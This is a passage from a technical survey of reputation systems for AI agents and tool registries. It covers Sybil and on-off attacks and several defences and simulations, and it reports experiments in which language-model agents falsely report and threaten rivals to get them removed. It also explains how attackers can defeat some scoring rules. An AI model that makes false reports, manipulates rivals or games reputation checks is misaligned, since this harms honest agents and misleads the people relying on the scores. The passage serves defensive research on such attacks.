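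These guarantees cover the score of each identity, not the total harm. In the example, each of the 1,000 fake accounts can have a score of 3 and cheat a different customer. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* studies this problem in networks whose members do work for one another, and concludes that resisting the most profitable Sybil attacks requires stronger conditions than Cheng and Friedman's. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol that limits the damage each malicious user can do. This limit is most useful if something else restricts how many users one party can control.

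A trusted starting point also excludes honest newcomers whom nobody reachable from it has rated. It also requires storing who trusts whom, which takes far more memory than two totals per provider. To save memory, an agent can instead keep private counters of its own experience, or a registry can accept reports only from a short list of trusted raters. Both options stop strangers from filing false reports but leave fewer outcomes to learn from.

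### Providers that exploit short records

*Limited records and reputation bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2014) models a seller that knows each new buyer can see only its last few actions, in order. Buyers who see a recent offence know that the seller is an opportunist, but they still trust it a little more after each good job because they expect it to behave until the offence drops out of view. In this "reputation bubble", their purchases help the seller regain a clean record, and a later buyer who can't see the offence suffers the loss when the seller offends again.

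A seller's incentives change when buyers see only how many of its last K jobs were good and how many were bad, and think it might be a seller that always does good work. If the seller cheats again just as its last offence drops out of the window, the count of offences stays at one. A seller that finds one offence worthwhile therefore has little reason to restore a clean record before cheating again, so the cycle of cleaning up and cheating is no longer profitable. In such models, a patient seller can always earn nearly as much as it would by committing to good work, even if K is 1.

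Buyers don't necessarily benefit from a longer window (a larger K). More of them see each bad job, but it makes up a smaller share of what they see. Suppose buyers accept any seller they expect to deliver good work at least 80 per cent of the time. One bad job in the last three might put them off, but one in the last ten probably wouldn't. A cut-off on the mean has the same weakness, because a long record makes regular cheating look tolerable. Buyers get good work nearly all the time in every equilibrium only if K is below a certain limit.

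These models assume that sellers can't alter their records. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) instead lets opportunistic sellers delete bad reports at a small cost, for instance by offering the customer a gift card. Buyers can't see how many reports are missing, so a record without failures proves little, and honest sellers can distinguish themselves only by the length of their records. If honest sellers usually stay in business for a long time, buyers distrust short records, so trust grows slowly. But an opportunist keeps investing in quality only if trust grows quickly enough to repay the investment. When sellers stay in the market long enough, these two conditions conflict, and even a small share of opportunists reduces a new seller's expected profit to about what it would earn if nobody trusted it.

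Pei cites a finding that 99.3 per cent of eBay reviews were positive although many customers were dissatisfied, which suggests that bad reports are disappearing, though some of those customers may have stayed silent. A registry can make deletions harder to hide by keeping a count of each provider's completed paid jobs that the provider can't reduce. If a tool has 600 reports for 1,000 jobs while similar tools have 900 reports for the same number, an agent has reason to be suspicious.

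### How much memory the defences need

Whether a defence fits into bounded memory depends mostly on whether it has to remember raters. Heavier penalties for failure need no extra memory. If each failure counts as five, a cut-off of 0.9 tolerates a failure rate of 2.2 per cent instead of 10. But an honest provider that succeeds 95 per cent of the time then scores only 0.79, and the number of false failures needed to move a rival with 100 reports from 0.9 to 0.7 falls from 29 to six. Getting a new provider name must also take money or effort, or cheats will restart under new names sooner. EscRepVote, a scheme for language-model agents, increases the penalty with repeated offences, which spares providers that fail only once.

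A deposit scheme stores one number per provider. In the earlier example, a provider with 100 successes could fail 11 jobs before it lost its customers. If it earns $20 from each failed job, the deposit has to exceed $220 to deter this. At 5 per cent interest, tying up $220 costs an honest provider $11 a year, so a deposit deters fewer honest newcomers than a fee of the same size. Friedman and Resnick note that somebody needs the authority to declare a deposit forfeit. If that decision is based on the counters, a rival that is falsely blamed also loses its deposit. Raters can put up a stake as well. MagMell, the design proposed in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, destroys a losing rater's stake instead of paying it to the other side. But disputes about criticism rarely reach a decision in its simulations, because the necessary evidence is usually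 missing.

Rater weighting needs two counters per rater. Jøsang and Ismail's formula gives no weight to raters without a record, but an account with three genuine successes can create records for new accounts. Its reports count at half weight, so by filing six positive reports for each of fifty new accounts, it can give each one a record of three successes. Those fifty accounts can then add 25 false successes to any tool by filing one report each.

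Limiting every rater to one vote per provider would reduce this to about seven. The registry would then have to record which raters have voted on which providers. A Bloom filter, a compact way of storing a set, needs about ten bits per vote if it may wrongly reject one new rater in a hundred. The rule still allows one false report per account, so 200 false successes take 200 accounts.

Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska added a filter for outlying raters to the beta reputation system. The filter computes a separate beta curve from each rater's reports on a provider. If the provider's overall score falls in the extreme tails of that curve, the filter discards the rater, recomputes the score and checks the remaining raters again. It stores two counters for each pair of rater and provider, and it works only while most reports are honest.

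The filter is much better at catching one persistent liar than many liars who each file few reports. Suppose a provider has 90 honest successes and 10 honest failures, and one liar adds 29 false failures, which lowers the score to 0.69. The liar's own curve has 99 per cent of its weight below 0.14, far below the score, so a filter with 1 per cent tails discards these reports. If 29 accounts file one false failure each, each account's curve has 99 per cent of its weight below 0.90. The overall score is well within that range, so the filter keeps all 29 reports.

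The table shows the extra memory for a registry with 10,000 providers and 100,000 raters, each of whom has rated 20 providers. The two basic counters for each provider take 20,000 numbers in total.

| Defence | Extra numbers stored | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier penalties for failure | 0 | cheaper false blame, earlier whitewashing |
| Deposits | 10,000 | needs a trusted decision on forfeiture |
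| Counter for completed jobs | 10,000 | can't distinguish deletion from silence |
| Rater weighting | 200,000 | accounts can build up one another's records |
| One vote per rater | 2 million | one false report per Sybil identity |
| Scores from a trusted start | 2 million or more | excludes unconnected newcomers |
| Discarding outlying raters | 4 million | many accounts with one lie each |

Four million numbers fit into about 16 megabytes, so an ordinary database can store the data for every defence in the table. But the last three exceed the fixed memory limit per provider, because their memory use grows with the number of raters. A registry can restore the limit by keeping individual votes for a set period, such as a month, then adding them to the counters and deleting them. If an attack goes undetected for that period, its false reports stay in the totals permanently unless forgetting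 removes them along with the honest ones.

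## Simulations with scripted agents

The formulas in the previous section cover one attack on one provider at a time. In a registry, many agents choose, use and rate providers at once, and each choice affects which provider gets the next report. Simulations can show these effects. The experimenter scripts how often each agent's work succeeds and how honestly it rates others, and can then check the final scores against the scripted behavior.

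### Attacks on Cairn

Chard and colleagues tested Cairn's scoring rule in simulations with agents that follow six scripts. In each interaction, one agent picks another, gives it a job, learns whether the answer was right and submits a rating. An honest rater gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Script | Answers | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | always right | truthful |
| Faulty | right with a fixed probability | truthful |
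| Persistent liar | always wrong | truthful |
| Slanderer | always wrong | 0 for everyone |
| Colluder | right only for its own clique | 1 inside the clique, 0 outside |
| Camouflage | right for a fixed number of jobs, then wrong | truthful |

The results are averages over 100 runs with different random draws. Chard and colleagues don't report the number of agents or the length of the runs.

For faulty agents, the final scores differed from the true success rates by 0.017 on average. Few tools in a live registry would get such accurate scores, because Cairn pulls every score towards 0.5 until enough evidence arrives. With the simulation's settings, a tool that succeeds 80 per cent of the time needs an effective sample size of about 120 before its score comes within 0.017 of the true rate. In the deployed service, where evidence loses half its weight every three days, the same tool with one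 rating a day would score about 0.63.

Chard and colleagues measured how well the scores identify liars with F1, which combines missed liars and false alarms in one number:

F1 = 2 × caught/(2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. One that catches eight of ten liars and wrongly flags one honest agent has an F1 of 16/19, or 0.84.

The result depended heavily on how agents chose whom to use. F1 was 1.00 when they chose at random, 0.94 when they chose in proportion to the scores, and 0.07 when they used only agents with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2. Even with no false alarms, an F1 of 0.07 means catching fewer than 4 per cent of the liars.

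The filter fails because it stops new evidence from coming in, like the rule in the section on verification that drops a tool after one failure. A newcomer's first rating of 0 lowers its score to 0.47, which is enough to disqualify it. As the evidence fades, the score rises back towards 0.5 but not above it, and the confidence falls, so the agent never qualifies again.

F1 measures how well the scores identify liars, though, not how many jobs the liars spoil. If a fifth of the agents are liars, random choice gives them a fifth of the jobs for the whole run, however low their scores are, while the filter gives them hardly any. Choosing agents in proportion to their scores looks like a better compromise than either. An agent that scores 0.1 gets one job for every nine that go to an agent that scores 0.9, which is enough to keep its record up to date.

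False ratings did little damage while most raters were honest, but as slanderers approached half of the raters, false alarms about honest agents rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent. Colluding cliques also escaped detection once they were no longer a minority.

A short calculation explains the threshold. Suppose a share x of the agents are colluders and all agents give ratings equally often. An honest agent gets 1 from honest raters and 0 from colluders, so its average rating is 1 − x. A colluder gets 1 from colluders and 0 from honest raters, so its average is x. The two averages are equal at x = 0.5, and above that the colluders rank first. The scores change gradually with x, and the collapse appears when a cut-off is used to label agents good or bad.

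The limit of one half therefore applies to a particular attack on flawless agents, and many real attacks would need fewer false raters. Suppose one tool succeeds 90 per cent of the time and its rival 80 per cent. If the rival's allies falsely blame only the better tool, they can put the rival ahead by supplying just over 11 per cent of the reports about it. The slanderers in the simulation blame everyone equally, which lowers all honest agents' scores by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged.

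Cairn detected 95 per cent of the camouflage agents after they turned bad, and the rest in longer runs. But detection wasn't permanent. When agents chose in proportion to the scores, a caught agent got few jobs, so its bad record faded and its score recovered. Other agents then used it again, and a few jobs failed before their bad ratings exposed it again.

Chard and colleagues also found a practical problem with forgetting. Cairn calculates the decay whenever an agent asks for a score but stores the result only when a new rating arrives. An agent that keeps an old copy of the score sees no change for a long time and then a sudden jump. The agent should therefore request the score again before each important choice.

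### One score for each skill

All of Cairn's scripts give an agent one level of ability. Separate counters for each skill would show where a tool is strong or weak, but each counter would record fewer outcomes. If a tool succeeds 80 per cent of the time, 20 outcomes give an estimate of its success rate with a typical error of 9 percentage points. If those outcomes are split evenly over four skills, each skill has only five, and the typical error for each is 18 points.

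Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied a compromise in which a score for one skill borrows evidence from related skills at a reduced weight β:

(direct successes + β × related successes)/(direct outcomes + β × related outcomes)

Suppose a converter succeeded on one of two contracts and 18 of 20 receipts. Its score for contracts is 0.50 if only contracts count and 0.86 if all jobs count equally. With β = 0.1, the 20 receipts count as two outcomes, and the score is (1 + 1.8)/(2 + 2) = 0.70.

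Their simulation had 12 agents and four skills in two related pairs, with 500 trials for each combination of settings. They measured regret, the gap in true success rate between the chosen agent and the best one, averaged over the skills. Borrowing helped most when agents differed widely and evidence was scarce. With an average gap of about 0.6 between two agents' success rates and only one outcome per agent and skill, regret was 0.107 with borrowing and 0.176 with separate scores. The advantage disappeared as outcomes accumulated, because separate scores became accurate without borrowing. When the agents were similar, a single overall score was good enough.

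The skills also have to be related. When they were not, borrowing at a fixed weight raised regret by 0.018. Xia and Wang avoided this increase by basing the weight on the correlation between the agents' results on the two skills.

Xia and Wang used published results from AppWorld to see whether real agents differ enough for skill scores to help. AppWorld is a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps and a program checks the outcome. The results covered 14 agents built on older models such as GPT-4o, each of which attempted the same 168 tasks, for 2,352 attempts in all. Xia and Wang treated each app as a skill. The best single agent averaged 0.743, while choosing the best agent for each app gave an average of 0.784.

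This gain of 0.041 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Xia and Wang chose the best agent for each app and measured the gain on the same results. On those results, choosing an agent for each app can never do worse than choosing one agent for all apps, even if the agents are equally good. Luck inflates the gain most when each app has few tasks, and the other AppWorld results fit this pattern, with gains of 0.059 to 0.089 in subsets with 9 to 12 tasks per app and 0.010 in a harder set with about 48. Xia and Wang instead attribute the differences to how strongly the skills are correlated. Choosing the agents on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half would help distinguish the two explanations.

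Borrowing also lets a provider earn a reputation on easy work and use it to get work it can't do. Xia and Wang added a scripted attacker to the AppWorld results. It had a perfect record in a note-taking app and no record or ability in the phone app. With β = 0.1, the attacker won the phone tasks, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94, close to the maximum of 1. The attacker didn't have to falsify any reports, so verifying its outcomes wouldn't have exposed it.

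A single successful note-taking job was enough for the attack to work. With no phone jobs on record, the formula becomes (β × 1)/(β × 1), which equals 1 for any positive β. Limiting the number of easy jobs or lowering β therefore doesn't stop the attack.

The attack takes this little effort because the formula has no prior. Under the flat prior, an honest agent with 22 successes in 24 phone jobs scores 23/26, or 0.885. An attacker with one note-taking success scores 1.1/2.1, or 0.52, and needs 67 such successes to overtake the honest agent. A prior is a partial defence that needs no extra counters, although 67 easy jobs may still take little effort.

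Only one of the four defences that Xia and Wang tested prevented the loss. It allows no borrowing for an agent that has no direct outcomes on the skill. An attacker can get past this rule by failing one phone job on purpose, after which it needed 64 note-taking successes to win the phone tasks. With two deliberate failures, it didn't win with up to 64 successes, the most they tried. It could also pass a single phone job to a competent agent and record a real success, which would give it a perfect phone score if the score has no prior.

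### Learning which raters to believe

Simulations of this kind are much older than language-model agents. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2005) used one in *Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources* to compare two ways of handling false reports. The first was the beta reputation system with a filter by Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska that discards raters who disagree with the majority. The second was TRAVOS, Teacy and colleagues' own method, in which an agent compares each rater's past reports with its own later experience.

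TRAVOS sorts a rater's reports into five ranges of predicted success rate, such as 0.2 to 0.4. For each range, the agent counts how many of the jobs that followed succeeded and how many failed. These two counts define a beta distribution, and the share of the distribution that lies within the range is the weight of the rater's next report in that range. The lower the weight, the further TRAVOS moves the report towards a neutral one.

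Teacy (2006), in *Agent-Based Trust and Reputation in the Context of Inaccurate Information Sources*, gives an example in which a rater reports 15 successes and 46 failures for a rival, predicting a success rate of about 0.25. When this rater made similar predictions before, 11 of the 15 jobs that followed succeeded. The rater's weight is therefore 0.0049, and its 61 claimed outcomes shrink to about 0.02. When its report is combined with those of two more reliable raters, this discounting raises the rival's score from 0.32 to 0.74.

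The simulation had 101 providers, with success rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and 20 raters. Accurate raters reported their experience unchanged, noisy raters added random errors, and lying raters reported a success rate of 0.9 as 0.1 and vice versa. The agent had never used the providers and had to estimate their success rates from the reports. Teacy and colleagues averaged the errors over 50 runs for each mix of raters.

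When half of the raters lied, both methods did better than guessing 0.5 for every provider, which gives an average error of 0.25. TRAVOS's error was never larger than the majority filter's, and it fell as the agent gained experience with the raters. The filter didn't improve, because it doesn't learn from the agent's own results. When all 20 raters lied, both methods did worse than guessing 0.5, although TRAVOS was less misled. The filter had a small advantage when every rater was noisy and the agent had fewer than ten past interactions with each. Random errors partly cancel out, so the average report was still useful.

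The agent needs a fair amount of experience before discounting works well. In another test with half of the raters lying, Teacy and colleagues let the agent combine the reports with its own experience of the providers. After ten interactions with each rater, the reports temporarily made its estimates worse than its own experience alone. After 20, they no longer did. With 20 raters, 20 interactions each means comparing 400 reports with outcomes, though one checked job can test every rater who reported on that provider.

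The method needs ten counters per rater, two for each of the five ranges, however many reports the rater files. For the registry with 100,000 raters in the previous section, it would store a million numbers, compared with 200,000 for the simpler rater weights and 4 million for the majority filter. That assumes agents trust the registry to keep one shared record of each rater's accuracy. Otherwise, each agent needs its own ten counters for every rater it consults.

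Teacy and colleagues acknowledge that TRAVOS assumes unchanging behaviour, so a rater can build up trust and then exploit it. Suppose a rater made predictions of 0.8 or more before 50 jobs, and 45 of those jobs succeeded. If the rater then starts praising a provider that always fails, the rater's weight stays above one half until the agent has seen six of those failures. Forgetting older results would help the agent notice the change sooner, but Teacy and colleagues left this for future work.

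### How far the results carry over

Running a simulation 100 times reduces random error, but all 100 runs share the same assumptions. In Cairn's simulation, raters always know whether an answer was right. The faulty verifier from the section on verification passes 90 per cent of good work and 30 per cent of bad work. If raters used it and colluders were a share x of the population, an honest agent's average rating would be 0.9 × (1 − x), and a colluder's would be x + 0.3 × (1 − x). The clique would overtake the honest agents at 37.5 per cent of the population instead of 50. If it learned to get 80 per cent of its bad work past the verifier, about 9 per cent of the population would be enough.

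The mix of agents also affects the results. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of liars and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest agents. Among 1,000 agents with 200 liars, its F1 is 0.86. With only 20 liars, it falls to 0.41 because the 49 false alarms outnumber the 18 liars it catches. F1 values from different simulations are therefore comparable only if the share of liars is similar. Errors in estimated success rates depend on the mix too. In Teacy and colleagues' evenly spread population, guessing 0.5 for every provider gives an average error of 0.25. In a registry where success rates are spread evenly between 0.8 and 0.95, the same guess would be off by 0.375 on average.

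Scripted attackers also don't react to the defence. A camouflage agent turns bad after a fixed number of jobs and stays bad, even as its score falls. A real provider could watch its public score and return to good work just before losing its customers. Bad results against scripts are therefore more informative than good ones, because an attacker who can adapt will also defeat any scoring rule that a fixed attack defeats, while a rule that survives may only have faced weak attacks.

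Researchers can replace the scripts with language models, as in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), or let the attacks evolve. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* plans a simulation of the second kind, which nobody has run yet. Attackers would control 5 per cent of the identities and use Sybil accounts, collusion, floods of generated papers, coordinated empty reviews or a mixture of these. The simulation would track how much the best strategy gains from one generation to the next, and how many honest participants would benefit from whitewashing. The plan fixes the protocol and success criteria in advance so that poor results would count as evidence against the design.

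## Experiments with language-model agents

Unlike the scripted attackers in the previous section, an agent built on a language model can read the rules of a market, see how well it is doing and work out for itself that it can use the reporting system to hurt its rivals. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt tested whether such agents do this and which ways of weighing their reports limit the damage.

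### Agents that report their rivals

The agents compete in one of three simulated environments.

- In social media marketing, 16, 32 or 64 agents each advertise a product, and 64 simulated users vote for the post they like best. An agent's reward is its number of votes.
- In the chatbot competition, the same numbers of agents meet in pairs to answer a user's request, and five simulated users pick the better answer.
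- In fishing, 4 to 20 agents share a lake of 3,000 fish. The stock regrows, but the fishery closes for everyone if fewer than 100 fish remain.

Each environment has written rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and any agent can report another for breaking them. In the simplest version, a single report removes the reported agent, which earns nothing from then on. Half of the agents are bad. Each simulation lasts up to 15 rounds, and Ye and Steinhardt ran every setting with eight random seeds.

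The experiments created bad agents in two ways. Some runs used the model Qwen3-Next-80B, fine-tuned (further trained) on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. The good agents had the same amount of training on good advice and secure code, so extra training alone can't explain any difference. In other runs, a prompt made the agents bad. The mildest prompt told them to win at all costs, a stronger one hinted that they could get rivals removed, and the strongest told them to do so by filing reports.

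The fine-tuned bad agents broke the rules more often than the good ones in all three environments. In marketing and the chatbot competition, a much larger share of their reports was also false, although nobody had trained them to lie about rivals. Some wrote in their reasoning that they were reporting an agent because its product competed with theirs. A few sent private messages that threatened rivals or asked other agents to report a third party. As a result, the simplest rule removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones.

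In the fishing case, the same fine-tuned agents mostly reported real violations. A marketing agent gains from the removal of any rival, honest or not, while a fishing agent gains most from the removal of those who overfish. A registry of interchangeable file converters is closer to the marketing case. Agents prompted to win at all costs didn't adapt this way, and in fishing they filed so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds.

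The rate of false reports didn't clearly depend on the number of agents, but it rose when Ye and Steinhardt increased the training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved much like the first.

It is debatable how much of this the agents discovered for themselves, because their instructions described the report function and warned that a report could get its target banned. In the chatbot competition, the instructions also included a sentence telling every agent to consider its place on the leaderboard and whether its last opponent deserved a report. The good agents had the same instructions but rarely filed false reports, so training led the bad agents to misuse the function.

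### Deciding which reports to check

One remedy is to check every report before acting on it. In the version that Ye and Steinhardt call Checked, the verifier is a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which reads the target's last three rounds of activity and removes the target only if it finds a clear violation. The platform must run one check per report, but a liar loses nothing when the verifier rejects its report. It can try again in the next round, and each attempt gives the verifier another chance to make a mistake. If the verifier wrongly confirmed 5 per cent of false reports, an honest agent falsely reported in 14 rounds would have about an even chance of removal.

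Backfire adds a punishment by removing any reporter whose report the verifier rejects. This stops persistent liars quickly, but it also removes honest agents that make a single mistake.

RepVote keeps two counters for each reporter, v for reports that the verifier confirmed and f for reports that it rejected. The reporter's reputation is a beta-binomial score with starting counts of 2 and 1:

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f)

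A new reporter starts with a reputation of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a running total for the target, and the platform runs a check only when that total reaches 2/3, so one report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check. After the check, the platform updates the counters of every agent that contributed and resets the total to zero. One rejected report lowers the newcomer's reputation to 1/2, so its next report triggers a check only if another report adds to the total.

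These counters rate agents as reporters, not as providers, so they don't measure the quality of an agent's posts or answers. The equivalent in a tool registry would be two counters per rater, used to decide whether a complaint about a tool is worth checking. The tool would still need its own success and failure counters.

EscRepVote makes each rejected report more expensive than the one before. The first counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9 and so on:

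(2 + v)/(3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f))

This takes no extra memory, because f alone determines the sum.

In both schemes, ordinary code does the counting and a language model only judges conduct. The negotiation experiments by Sarker and colleagues divide the work similarly. This division matters because a language model's memory of events may be short. Ye and Steinhardt's agents kept only their last five rounds in context, so the counters were the only lasting record of how reliable a reporter had been.

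### How mixed reporters keep their influence

A reporter can exploit RepVote by mixing true reports with false ones. If it files two true reports for every false one, its reputation never ends a cycle below 2/3. If it files one true report for every two false ones, its reputation falls to 1/3, which is too low to trigger a check alone but still adds to the total.

Tripling the weight of every rejected report penalizes steady lying more but doesn't stop it. A reporter that lies half the time settles at a reputation of 1/4 instead of 1/2. With any fixed weight, a reporter can lie at some steady rate and keep a reputation of 2/3 or above. EscRepVote prevents this because the penalties grow with the square of the number of reports, while the credits grow only in proportion to that number.

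The table applies Ye and Steinhardt's formulas to a reporter trying to keep its reputation at 2/3 or above. It assumes the verifier is always right.

| Weight of rejected reports | True reports needed to offset 1 false report | To offset 5 false reports | Most false reports among 300 | Most false reports among 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 (RepVote) | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Always 3 | 6 | 30 | 42 | 428 |
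| 3, 6, 9 and so on (EscRepVote) | 6 | 90 | 9 | 30 |

The reporter can file all its true reports before its false ones, just as a provider in an on-off attack behaves well before behaving badly. After 200 true reports, RepVote allows 100 consecutive false ones, while EscRepVote allows only seven.

Escalation also makes persistent liars lose influence faster. Suppose an agent has five rejected reports and none confirmed. Under RepVote its reputation is 1/4, so it can still trigger a check alone by reporting the same target in three different rounds. Under EscRepVote its reputation is 1/24, so it would need 16 rounds, but the simulation lasts only 15.

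The same arithmetic also penalizes honest reporters. If the verifier rejects every tenth report from an honest agent, the agent's reputation falls below 2/3 at about its 30th report and never recovers after the 40th. Fifteen rounds are probably too few to show this, but a registry that runs for years would have to combine escalation with forgetting, which nobody has tested.

Two more features of the simulations favour the counters. The agents couldn't whitewash a ruined record. They also never saw their own reputation or learned whether the verifier had confirmed their reports, so they couldn't aim for two true reports per lie. The experiments therefore test escalation against agents that lie often, but not against agents that manage their records.

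### Where the escalating penalty wins and loses

Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism by tracking the shares of rule-breaking and compliant agents it had removed by each round. Random removals score 1. A score of 2 means roughly that the mechanism removed twice as large a share of the rule-breakers as of the compliant agents. The three environments and four kinds of bad agent give 12 settings, and the table shows six of them. The last column compares EscRepVote's spending on checks with that of Checked.

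| Setting | Simplest rule | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote | Relative cost of EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 | 0.76 |
| Chatbots, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 | 0.63 |
| Fishing, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 | 1.06 |
| Marketing, told to misuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 | 1.71 |
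| Chatbots, told to misuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 | 0.75 |
| Fishing, told to misuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 | 0.69 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. In the remaining setting, marketing agents prompted to win at all costs, it scored 3.25, just behind RepVote at 3.26 and Checked at 3.38. RepVote, the plain beta-binomial count, was less dependable. It beat Checked in nine settings but did worse than Checked with fine-tuned chatbot agents, where a platform would have been better off checking every report than relying on the counters.

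Backfire ranked first in five settings, all with prompts that hinted at or ordered false reports. It removes liars directly, so agents that lie more are removed sooner. EscRepVote only stops counting their reports, and the liars stay until another agent reports them for breaking a rule. This is why EscRepVote did much worse than Backfire among chatbots told to misuse reports. But with fine-tuned chatbot agents, Backfire did worse than random removal. It also removes good agents when they make a mistake or when the verifier wrongly rejects a true report.

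RepVote clearly beat EscRepVote in the fishing experiment with fine-tuned agents. Most reports there were true, so heavy penalties for a few mistakes may have silenced useful reporters.

EscRepVote saved little on checks overall, with an average cost 0.99 times that of Checked across the 12 settings. It cost less in eight settings, but up to 71 per cent more in the other four. The argument for using it therefore depends on its more accurate removals.

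The scores are also noisy. When Ye and Steinhardt ran EscRepVote with four seeds instead of eight, its score for marketing with fine-tuned agents was 3.40 instead of 2.76. They also varied the weight of the first rejected report. With chatbot agents prompted to win at all costs, weights of 1, 3, 5 and 7 gave scores of 4.43, 3.13, 6.61 and 3.64. They attribute such jumps to chance. Chance variation that large could also produce many of the gaps between mechanisms. The overall pattern, in which EscRepVote beat RepVote in ten settings and Checked in ten, is stronger evidence than any single score.

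All these scores depend on labels from a language model, GPT-5 mini, for which agents broke the rules. A stronger judge built on GPT-5.4 agreed with 81 to 89 per cent of the labels, and most of the disagreements were violations that GPT-5 mini had missed. The stronger judge found violations by 13 per cent of the agents GPT-5 mini had cleared in marketing, 28 per cent in the chatbot competition and 37 per cent in fishing. Ye and Steinhardt conclude that their violation rates are conservative. The missed violations also distort the comparison of mechanisms, because removing one of these agents counts as a mistake even when the removal was justified. GPT-5 mini could also read the agents' reasoning, which the small verifier couldn't, so it may have labelled some agents as violators for motives that no report could prove.

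Both models that played the bad agents date from 2025. Newer models may hide their motives better or learn to keep a good record as reporters. Ye and Steinhardt also left out attacks on the verifier, such as a post with hidden instructions to clear its author. The simulations therefore show that language models can use a reporting system against honest rivals, but not how often current models would do so.

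### Two counters among agents that answer the same question

Zhang and colleagues tested scores that rate agents on the work itself. Their system, MiniRep, is for groups of agents that answer the same question and combine their answers by weighted vote. Each experiment used ten agents, three of them malicious. Most of the scoring methods let only the seven highest-rated agents vote on each question.

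One of the competing methods is an ordinary beta reputation score. After each question, a small verifier model estimates the quality of every agent's answer as a number u between 0 and 1. The method splits u between the agent's two counters, as Cairn does with its ratings. It uses a flat prior and no forgetting. The agent's voting weight on the next question is proportional to its posterior mean.

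The experiments used 100 tasks each from MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval Pro (programming) and GoEmotions (labelling the emotions in short texts). Zhang and colleagues combined four mixes of strong and weak models, four choices of malicious agents and seven attacks, for 112 attack conditions per dataset. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first without an attack and then averaged over the attack conditions.

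| Dataset | Equal votes | Beta score | MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 59.25 / 43.75 | 55.25 / 54.37 | 66.75 / 61.95 |
| HumanEval Pro | 79.50 / 51.75 | 76.75 / 73.87 | 77.75 / 78.15 |
| GoEmotions | 18.50 / 10.71 | 21.50 / 19.59 | 21.75 / 21.16 |

On MATH, the beta score performed best under attack among MiniRep's seven competitors. It lost less than one point to attacks, while MiniRep lost almost five and equal votes lost more than 15. Two counters per agent were therefore enough to remove most of the damage from these attacks, but they lowered the result by four points when nobody attacked.

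Three attackers can do this much damage under equal votes because honest agents disagree on hard problems. When the honest answers scatter, three identical wrong answers may be the largest group. If seven honest agents agree, three attackers can't outvote them, even if the attackers have perfect records, unless the honest agents' average weight is below 3/7 of the attackers' average.

MiniRep stores more information and also analyzes the current answers before the vote. Its memory is still bounded, at about 15 numbers per agent. These include long-term and recent quality, a record of suspicious answers, and a countdown that reduces an agent's influence for at least three questions after an alarm.

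For each new question, MiniRep estimates the quality of every answer from its agreement with other models' answers and from the verifier's judgement. A small neural network checks for signs of manipulation, such as a false claim that the other agents agree. MiniRep can flag up to three of the ten answers as suspicious, which sharply reduces their weight. It also limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same model, so that three equally trusted copies count as 1.11 agents instead of three. This would help defend against Sybil identities, but the registry would have to identify the model behind each agent, and a publisher with fifty fake accounts has every reason to conceal it.

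Most of MiniRep's lead on MATH seems to come from choosing better answers rather than from resisting attacks. MiniRep was 11.5 points ahead of the beta score without an attack and 7.6 points ahead with one. Zhang and colleagues' other measurements support this reading. The beta score let at least one attacker's answer into the vote on 31 per cent of the attacked tasks, and the final answer matched an attacker's in 41 per cent of those cases. The figures for MiniRep were 51 and 26 per cent. With both methods, therefore, an attacker's answer entered the vote and the final answer matched an attacker's on roughly 13 per cent of attacked tasks.

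MiniRep also fails to catch most attackers. On MATH, for the five kinds of attack used to train its detectors, it flagged about 35 per cent of the malicious answers and 9 per cent of the others. The verifier rated 98 per cent of the malicious answers as poor, but also 45 per cent of the rest, some of which were honest mistakes. Zhang and colleagues didn't test MiniRep with parts of it switched off, so we don't know how much each part contributes.

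The two counters also held up when malicious agents behaved well for 30 programming tasks and then attacked on the remaining 70. In one test with strong models among the attackers, accuracy fell from 83 to 45 per cent with equal votes and from 79 to 75 per cent with the beta score, but rose from 79 to 81 per cent with MiniRep. The beta score would have reacted more slowly after a longer honest period.

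MiniRep's advantage also depends on having some good answers to choose from. In the groups with only weaker models, the beta score slightly beat MiniRep on MATH under attack, by 36.0 per cent to 35.7. On HumanEval Pro, MiniRep's average lead over the best competitor was only 0.23 points. A score from 100 tasks typically has an error of four or five points, and averaging over the 112 conditions doesn't remove this error because they reuse the same tasks.

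These experiments only partly test manipulation by language models. Real models supplied the answers, including the honest mistakes, but scripts then inserted the attacks into stored answers. Zhang and colleagues also left out the debate that would normally come before the vote, and no agent could persuade another or react to its own falling weight.

### Sellers that see their own score

The marketplace experiments in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) are closer to the problem of choosing a provider. Language models act as sellers, each with a real product from a brand's catalogue, and write their own listings. They may invent features, such as a certification that the product doesn't have. The simulator has the true product details, but the platform receives only complaints. Some misled buyers don't complain, and some satisfied buyers complain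 by mistake.

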